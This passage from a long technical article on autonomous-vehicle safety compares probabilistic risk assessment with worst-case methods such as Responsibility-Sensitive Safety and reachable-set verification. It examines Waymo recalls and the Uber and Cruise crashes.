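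Checking takes longer when events are rare. If pedestrians step out from behind one van in 1,000, a fleet should encounter about three in 3,000 passes, so 3,000 passes without one are enough to reject that figure with 95% confidence. Confirming with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 passes in which no pedestrian steps out. The vans also have to be comparable. An average over industrial estates and primary schools could be correct overall but far too low outside the schools. Defenders point out that a car often needs only to rank its options correctly, and that it can use the upper end of a range when there is little evidence. Using the upper end is sound, but it makes the car slower, and speed is part of the reason for assessing risk while driving.

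Small risks can also accumulate even when every estimate is right. A risk of one in 10,000 per second amounts to a 30% chance over an hour. In the van example, 50 km/h was acceptable at 2.6 serious injuries per million passes. If 1,000 cars each passed 100 such vans a day, they would seriously injure about 95 people a year. No single moment in the logs would look like a mistake, so testers have to add up the estimated risk over whole journeys and over the fleet. A designer can set a yearly limit for the fleet and use it to calculate the limit for each pass. To keep this fleet below one serious injury a year, the limit would have to be about 0.03 per million passes instead of 10, and the cars would slow down for every van.

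### When the car trades a rule for convenience

Many planners add up risk, delay and comfort, each with its own weight, and take the path with the best total. The training rewards for iPrism's controller work similarly. But a large enough gain in convenience can then outweigh a serious rule. At the stopped school bus, for example, a guaranteed 40-second delay could outweigh a tiny estimated risk, so the car would drive past.

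The weights can also imply values that nobody would defend openly. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves 2.4 seconds over a 50-metre stretch beside the van. At a risk of 2.6 serious injuries per million passes, weights that favour 50 km/h make a serious injury count for less than about 11 days of lost travel time. The designers probably never chose that figure, and may have adjusted the weights until the ride no longer annoyed passengers.

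In the logs, this failure appears as cases where the car broke a rule when the estimated risk was low, often after a long delay. Testers can provoke it by keeping the danger the same and increasing the delay. If the car waits behind the bus for 20 seconds but not for 60, a long enough delay outweighs the rule. Supporters of risk assessment can reply that human drivers make the same trade-off and that a written weight can at least be inspected. They can also take the most serious rules out of the sum, so that the planner compares only paths that obey them. The car then waits behind the bus however long the delay, and it uses its risk estimates to decide how to approach and how far back to stop.

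## Worst-case safety distances, a method between the two

A rule that the car may never break for convenience can be a fixed instruction, such as waiting behind a school bus, or a formula that engineers set before the journey. The car recalculates the result as it drives, using the speeds and distances it measures. The best-known example gives the distance a car should keep from the one ahead in case that car suddenly brakes hard. The formula is the same on every trip, like a barrier, but its result depends on the live scene, as in dynamic risk assessment. It contains no probabilities, however, so the required distance is the same whether sudden stops happen once a day or once in ten years.

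### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They concede that no car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by traffic can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only way to never be surrounded is to stay parked. RSS therefore has the narrower aim that the car should never cause an accident and should leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes.

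RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. Don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way if others don't give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to the minimum following distance *d*:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

- *v* is the follower's speed and *u* is the leader's speed.
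- ρ is the follower's response time.
- *a* is the hardest the follower might accelerate during the response time.
- *b* is the least the follower will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest the leader might brake.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops. The last term is the distance the leader covers. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

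Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the leader brakes, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The leader needs 25 metres to stop. The follower must therefore stay at least 40.4 metres behind, or about two seconds.

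If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the follower has ρ seconds in which it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped. This prevents a collision because the gap is still just long enough for this response when it first falls below *d*. The follower therefore cannot hit the leader before it stops or regains a safe gap, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, though only for distances along the lane.

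On a road with several lanes, two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the same checks to driving functions that run on a computer outside the car. Any network delay then adds to the response time. In the example, an extra 0.1 seconds would add about 3 metres to the gap.

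### The values behind the guarantee

The required distance depends heavily on how hard the designers assume each car can brake:

| Follower brakes at least | Leader brakes at most | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 25 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65 m |

Suppose an autonomous car follows another car at 22 metres because its designers assumed it would brake at 6 m/s², but its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the autonomous car could hit it at 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The safety proof is still correct, but it assumes that the autonomous car can brake at 6 m/s².

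The fourth row could describe a wet road. Rain lengthens both cars' stopping distances, so the formula can give a shorter gap than on a dry road. The shorter gap is enough if both cars have as little grip as assumed, but it is dangerous if the leader has much better tyres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than assumed. But if a car assumed extremely hard braking, it would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

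Regulators have set few of these values. IEEE's overview of its standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) cites only two examples. A German rule lets designers assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider in a set of common situations. For a car following another vehicle, these include how hard that vehicle might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include how fast the pedestrian might move, how quickly they might change direction and how long they might take to respond. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. A developer that follows the standard must therefore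 address each item, and an assessor can check that it has, but the standard does not set a pass mark for any situation.

Choosing the values is difficult. The working group's review of published measurements found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians at junctions, but a maximum of 12.4 m/s for somebody running. A pedestrian three metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s but in a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s, so a car that allowed for the higher speed on every street would hardly move.

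IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and validate them. According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the overall system is safe.

### Reachable sets and a way out

A following distance protects against one car in one direction. Matthias Althoff and his group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) use a more general method. For every other road user, the software calculates the *reachable set*, which here means all the positions that road user could legally reach over the next few seconds. The car's planned path must never put it where another road user could be at that moment.

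In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff list the assumptions that keep the sets to a manageable size. They assume that other vehicles accelerate and brake only up to a limit, stop accelerating at a set speed, don't reverse, and move only into lanes with traffic going the same way. If a driver violates one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that driver.

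Even so, the sets grow quickly. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and keeps to a limit of 15 m/s, then after one second it could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch of its lane. That stretch grows to 17.5 metres after two seconds and 32.5 metres after three. In dense traffic, the sets soon cover the whole road, so a car that had to avoid all of them for ten seconds could not go anywhere.

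The group's solution is to check only the start of the planned path, together with an emergency manoeuvre that follows it:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, using its best guess of what others will do.
2. The safety software finds the last moment on that path from which the car could still escape, whatever legal moves the others make.
3. It adds a *fail-safe manoeuvre* from that moment, such as braking or swerving, that takes the car to a place where it can remain safe. The middle of a junction doesn't qualify.
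4. If this succeeds, the car starts along the path and the software repeats the check. If it fails, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous check.

The previous manoeuvre still works because the software had already allowed for every legal move. The ordinary planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the car follows its plan only while a safe manoeuvre is still available.

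Designers still have to decide how gentle the fail-safe manoeuvre should be. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle braking takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger, and the car drives more cautiously as a result. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues call the goal *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. RSS has a similar aim, but Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, criticise it for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The criticism is fair, but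 their own method at first assumes that people obey the law and drops that assumption only after somebody breaks it, which may be too late.

### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already reported tests of an early version on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later carried out 127 runs with a BMW 7 Series on a fenced test track, and the car remained safe in all of them. They used foam dummies as obstacles and simulated all the moving vehicles and pedestrians. In some runs they replaced the ordinary planner with one that chose random speeds and weaved without reacting to obstacles. In one of these, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car before the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just in time.

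The runs are good evidence that a real car can follow the emergency plans, some of which were violent swerves. They are weaker evidence about how the method handles traffic, because the software assumed that other vehicles would accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², half the German figure, and that pedestrians would move at no more than 2 m/s, slower than a jog.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) covers more complicated traffic. Pek recorded a left turn, a lane change and a jaywalking pedestrian in the Munich area and replayed them on a computer. In the left turn, the software could not rule out a collision with oncoming traffic while a cyclist was still crossing, so the car slowed for the junction and turned once the cyclist had passed. Pek also tested the left turn and the jaywalking case with a planner that ignored other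 road users. The safety software prevented collisions in both, though it intervened more often.

In the jaywalking test, a pedestrian stepped out in front of a passing car. The method's rules forbid this, so the software would normally have excluded the possibility. Pek removed the rule for that pedestrian in advance and suggested that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove it. The guarantee would then depend on that program's predictions.

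Pek and Althoff also measured how often the software would interfere with normal driving. A person drove a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich four times in afternoon traffic, and the researchers ran the checks on the recordings. They reported the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks over 21 minutes, 101 failed, or 1.6%. Pek sorted them by hand:

| Reason the check failed | Number | Justified |
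|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Car's picture of the scene too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Calculation failed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped road | 7 | No |

So 54 of the 101 interventions would have been unnecessary. Better software could prevent many of these, since the largest group came from traffic rules not yet programmed. In the longest unnecessary intervention, the car would have slowed from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds, a deceleration of 2.7 m/s². A driver close behind would certainly have noticed. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed immediately, which is hard to believe with braking this strong.

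The 1.6% is also not a forecast for an automated car, because the software treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as a plan for the next six seconds, which no real planner would do. Pek reports no unsafe situation that the software classified as safe, but this follows from the method's definition of safety and is not a separate finding.

Calculation speed was once a major obstacle, but in the Munich study, prediction and planning together took about 36 milliseconds. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) still describes accurate real-time checks in complex traffic as unfeasible. Both can be true because the Munich group uses simplified models. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, these models can move more freely than real road users, so their reachable sets include every real possibility and some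 impossible ones. This makes the car more cautious without making it less safe. The 2025 paper proposes a neural network to speed up the calculation, which would weaken the guarantee unless someone can bound the network's errors.

Later work has used the same fallback with other planners. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of its decision-making software to supply a fail-safe path along with its plan. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) let a large language model rank possible driving actions, then calculate whether each one leaves the car a safe and legal path. The car takes the first action that passes, or a fail-safe path if none does. They tested this in simulation and state that how safe the car is depends on how accurately the system predicts other road users.

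### The dispute over worst cases

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, who developed SINADRA, object to planning for the worst case. In Fraunhofer's description of the LOPAAS project, its manager, Rasmus Adler, argues that worst-case calculations slow vehicles down and make it hard to assess several risks at once, such as a pedestrian appearing on the left and a cyclist on the right. He wants cars to assess risk without overestimating all of it.

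The first complaint can be measured in lane capacity. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane can carry about 2,670 cars an hour with 22-metre gaps but only 1,600 with 40-metre gaps.

Studies of recorded traffic suggest that no single set of values avoids the problem. *VLM-CASE* (2026) sums up several studies that fitted RSS to everyday driving, noting that values that match average human behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. The paper adapts the limits to the surroundings with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, estimates the limits from road users' recent movements.

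Both ideas make the car less cautious when conditions are good, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that fixed values were meant to remove. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so estimates of the leader's maximum braking based on recordings may be too low. If the estimate is 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap in the original example falls from 40 to 32 metres. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 8 m/s.

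In one study, 31 people tried adaptive cruise control in a BMW driving simulator, with and without Pek's safety software. They felt significantly safer with the software in four of five scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. But the version with the software also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version did not use, so some of the improvement may have come from that information.

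Adler's second complaint is only partly right. RSS calculates an acceleration limit for each road user separately and applies the strictest. Reachable sets combine everyone's possible positions into one forbidden area. Both methods therefore account for the cyclist as well as the pedestrian. But when every path crosses somebody's reachable set, a worst-case check rejects every path, whether the chance of a collision is one in two or one in a million. A risk estimate can still identify the least dangerous path.

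The other side's main reply is that a probability estimate cannot guarantee anything. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out that if a car plans around the most likely behaviour of others, its plan is safe only if they behave that way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that driving statistics cannot provide the guarantee either. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the planning software. This is a strong argument against proving safety by mileage alone, but a weaker one against estimating risk on the road, because a car can use such estimates without anyone claiming that they prove it safe.

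The worst-case guarantee also depends on probability. Somebody has to decide that a car ahead braking at 8 m/s² is reasonably foreseeable and one braking at 12 m/s² is not, and by IEEE's definition that depends on how often such braking happens. Engineers who use RSS set this limit once, in advance, and anyone can inspect it. A car that estimates risk makes a similar judgement several times a second and can account for a wet road or a nervous driver ahead, but its estimates are much harder to check.

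## Failures on the road and the fixes that followed

In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in an automated car must send NHTSA a recall report describing the defect, how the company discovered it and how it will fix it. The company writes the report, so the diagnosis is its own. Recalling a driverless taxi seldom means taking it to a garage, because the company owns the car and can send it new software or restrict where it drives.

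Waymo filed at least six of these reports between May 2025 and November 2026. Those on school buses, closed freeway lanes and flooded roads are the most useful here because they describe cars that kept driving where a firm limit would have stopped them. Investigations of crashes involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise taxi in 2023 add detail about what the software had computed in the seconds around each crash.

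### School buses

The first federal investigation began in October 2025 with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice that followed media reports. Two months later, Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had software to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

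The older software had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. Keeping clear of priority vehicles is also a sensible aim, since a driverless car could otherwise block a fire engine. The danger came from combining the older software with the changed predictions. School buses are too small a share of traffic for the problem to show up in an average prediction error.

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. But Claims Journal's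 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo has not disclosed whether its software weights these aims numerically or ranks them in a fixed order. The case is therefore good evidence about the judgements a car makes while driving, but only indirect evidence about the risk estimates that systems such as SINADRA calculate. The fix still resembles the advice not to weigh the most serious rules against other aims.

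Waymo's fix did not end the violations. On 24 November, a week after the company had finished installing it, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and whether a fix existed. The district counted another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Waymo nevertheless said that week that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance. By late January the district's total had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

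*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, details one of the later incidents, in which how the car ranked its aims does not seem to have been the problem. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.

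The car then asked a remote assistance worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the stop, four of them before the Waymo moved.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On the facts so far, a rule to stay still for active signals could not have helped once the car accepted that the signals were off. The failure was in the sensing, part of which a person supplied. A designer could require the car's own cameras to confirm that the arms have folded before a remote "No" lets it move. The car would occasionally wait for minutes behind a parked bus, but that delay is acceptable because moving while the signals are active could kill a child.

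In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, but it has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

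That finding shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have helped. The fix was complete about eight weeks after the faulty behaviour began, and the period afterwards was much longer. In an invented example, if 40 of 100 incidents fell in those eight weeks and 60 in the next 30 school weeks, the rate would have dropped from five a week to two. Waymo's fleet also grew over the year, so the rate per mile would have dropped further. Without the real numbers, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell how much the fix helped.

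Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but it does not mean that no car passed a bus. A citation requires a camera or a witness and a decision to issue it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The event that Waymo counts as the first did not lead to a citation.

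The Austin and Atlanta school districts had asked Waymo for a simpler fix, which was to stop offering rides during pick-up and drop-off hours. That barrier relies only on the time and a map, so it would work even if the cars misread stop arms. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Given the violations that followed, the districts' caution looks justified, although a daily suspension would also have put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too.

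### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have driven into freeway construction zones in several episodes, each followed by a change intended to prevent more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the April and May episodes. The figures for October and November come from the next recall report, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

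| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed areas | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
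| 9 November | 3, into lanes closed off with cones | Stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets |

Waymo attributed the May entries to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A firmer limit on entering closures would address the first failure but not the second, because a car can't apply the limit to a closure it doesn't recognise. For Phoenix, Waymo described only a failure to recognise the signs.

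A car that compares hazards as it drives might move into a closed lane. If a lorry is alongside and traffic is merging, the planner could rate the empty lane beyond the cones as the safest place on the road, because the sensors detect nothing in it. Cones, like a stop arm, warn of dangers that the car cannot detect for itself, such as workers, a parked roller or a missing surface that may be 300 metres further on.

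A passenger's account of the May incidents suggests that the scene was confusing in this way. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a lane merge. His description of the ride cannot show what the software had calculated.

The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and ranked them more appropriately against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which can still help when recognition comes late. With the reaction time and braking used in the van example, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 24 metres from 34 mph. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made its remote workers better able to help a car that had entered one.

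Waymo reported further entries into construction zones from October. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Besides the construction zone entries, the DMV cited a car that appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

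News reports disagree about when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, one of the incidents behind the ban. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 5 November, the day before the software update. Rivers gives 9 November for what seems to be the same event, and KQED, writing on 17 November, places it in the previous week. The later date is more likely. If it is correct, the update failed within three days.

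Waymo then filed recall 26E086, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. As of 30 November, the recall had no final remedy. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which will prevent further entries but leaves the software's weakness in place. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

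The company emphasises that none of these entries caused a collision or injury, and calls them "largely isolated incidents". A fair assessment would also need the number of closures its cars handled correctly, which the recall reports do not include. Eleven entries in six weeks would be a failure rate of about 2% if the cars had met 500 closures, but only about 0.02% if they had met 50,000.

Three cars entered the same closure, so it is hard to call the errors "isolated". Human drivers mostly misread cones independently of one another, but the cars in a fleet run similar software and can all make the same mistake at the same place. A fleet operator can prevent repeat entries by automatically closing that stretch of road to its other cars after the first one. This works even if the cars can't interpret cones, as long as the operator can reliably detect that one car has gone wrong.

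### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The defect Waymo identified was that its cars tended to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

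Perception therefore worked at least well enough to flag a hazard, but the car responded wrongly. Waymo does not explain why this happened only on faster roads. One possible reason is that a car that stops there may be hit from behind.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely deep water must be before a car should drive on. If stopping carries a 2% chance of a rear-end collision with a harm of 0.3, its expected harm is 0.006. If driving into deep water has a harm of 0.5 and driving into shallow water has none, driving on is better only when the chance of deep water is below 1.2%. Slowing down is a poor compromise between stopping and driving on. It reduces the risk of losing grip in shallow water, but it doesn't make the road passable once the water is deep enough to float the car.

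On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to exclude from the ODD more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This works only for floods that someone can anticipate. The interim remedy did not change how the car responds to water, so a burst water main on a dry day could still lead to the same mistake.

All 3,791 affected vehicles had received the restrictions by the end of 20 April. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development. It told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Neither document shows whether the restrictions have since kept cars out of floods. In late November, Rivers compared the new freeway restriction with the flood recall, as another case in which Waymo had limited where its cars could go while working on a repair.

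### Recognising when a limit applies

In the school-bus and freeway recalls, Waymo responded partly by moving a limit up the ranking. That change helps only when the cars recognise the situation the limit covers. Suppose a fleet meets 100 closed lanes. The cars fail to recognise two of them and drive in. They recognise the other 98 but still enter five, because avoiding something else ranks higher. Fixing the ranking cuts the entries from seven to two. Preventing the last two requires better recognition, a second source such as a road authority's list of closures, or a decision to stay off the road.

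A limit also has to stay in force until the danger has passed. The other recall Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car seems to have dropped the instruction when it could no longer see the officer.

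At both the junction and the school bus, a designer can reduce this danger by *latching* the limit, which means keeping it on until the car has positive evidence that it no longer applies. If an officer disappears behind a van, for example, the car keeps waiting to be waved through. But the car can get stuck if the officer has gone home, so there must be another way to release the limit, such as a remote worker with a clear view. That worker can also be wrong, as happened in the Austin incident. Waymo finished its update for hand signals on 6 November, too recently to know whether the fix will last.

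Even solid obstacles can be hard to recognise. Waymo's May 2025 recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar roadway barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release. These collisions need not involve a trade-off, because a car with a strict rule against hitting gates will still hit one if it does not recognise a thin bar or a hanging chain as an obstacle.

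Limits that depend on the time and place avoid much of this difficulty, and a crash in January 2026 shows where they might help. A Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It happened at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The case closely resembles the example of the pedestrian behind the van. A lower speed limit near schools at those hours would not require an estimate of how likely a hidden child is, but it would also slow the car on every quiet morning.

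Companies file recall reports only when something has gone wrong, so the reports are biased as evidence. If a Waymo car sensibly crosses a solid line to get around a fallen tree, no one reports it to NHTSA. The recalls show how judgement on the road can override a limit, but not how often this happens or whether rigid rules would have caused fewer accidents overall. For example, a car that always stopped for water would be safe in San Antonio, but it would also block the road at every large puddle.

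### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator who was supposed to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, includes a detailed record of what the software made of her:

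| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
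| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounded a warning and began to slow |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The radar first picked her up when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. With a half-second reaction and firm braking, it could have stopped in under 40 metres. The weakness was in how the software used the sensors' measurements. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so she appeared stationary. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg was.

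A much simpler system might have done better. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, so a program that kept her past positions and assumed she would keep the same speed could have predicted the collision without classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. This is a strong reason for designers of risk assessment to predict an object's movement independently of its label, or at least to keep its past positions when the label changes.

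A fixed rule then made the software delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to react. If full braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake hard. If not, it would sound a warning and slow gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

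The one-second delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of that second, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, it would have reached her at about 17 mph, a speed at which a person is far more likely to survive. She would also have had almost half a second longer to move out of the way.

Uber had also disabled a barrier that came with the car, Volvo's emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but the difference from the actual crash is large enough to make it hard to dismiss.

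According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The crash cannot be blamed entirely on either of the approaches compared here, because the software predicted badly, a fixed delay made that error more dangerous, and the operator who was supposed to catch such errors was not watching the road.

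Uber removed the delay, allowed its system to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified Herzberg correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original impact. A fix made in response to a crash should pass a replay of it, so this result is reassuring only about that crash. Uber resumed limited testing at the end of 2018, but the changes were never tested in a large driverless service. It sold the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in early 2021.

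### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The car in the Tempe crash did too little, whereas a Cruise car made a crash much worse five years later by moving again after it had stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph.

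Pulling over was a fixed response, intended to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stopped position where it endangers itself and others as little as possible. This is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash and block ambulances. Cruise's software was supposed to determine whether the car should pull over after a collision or stay where it was.

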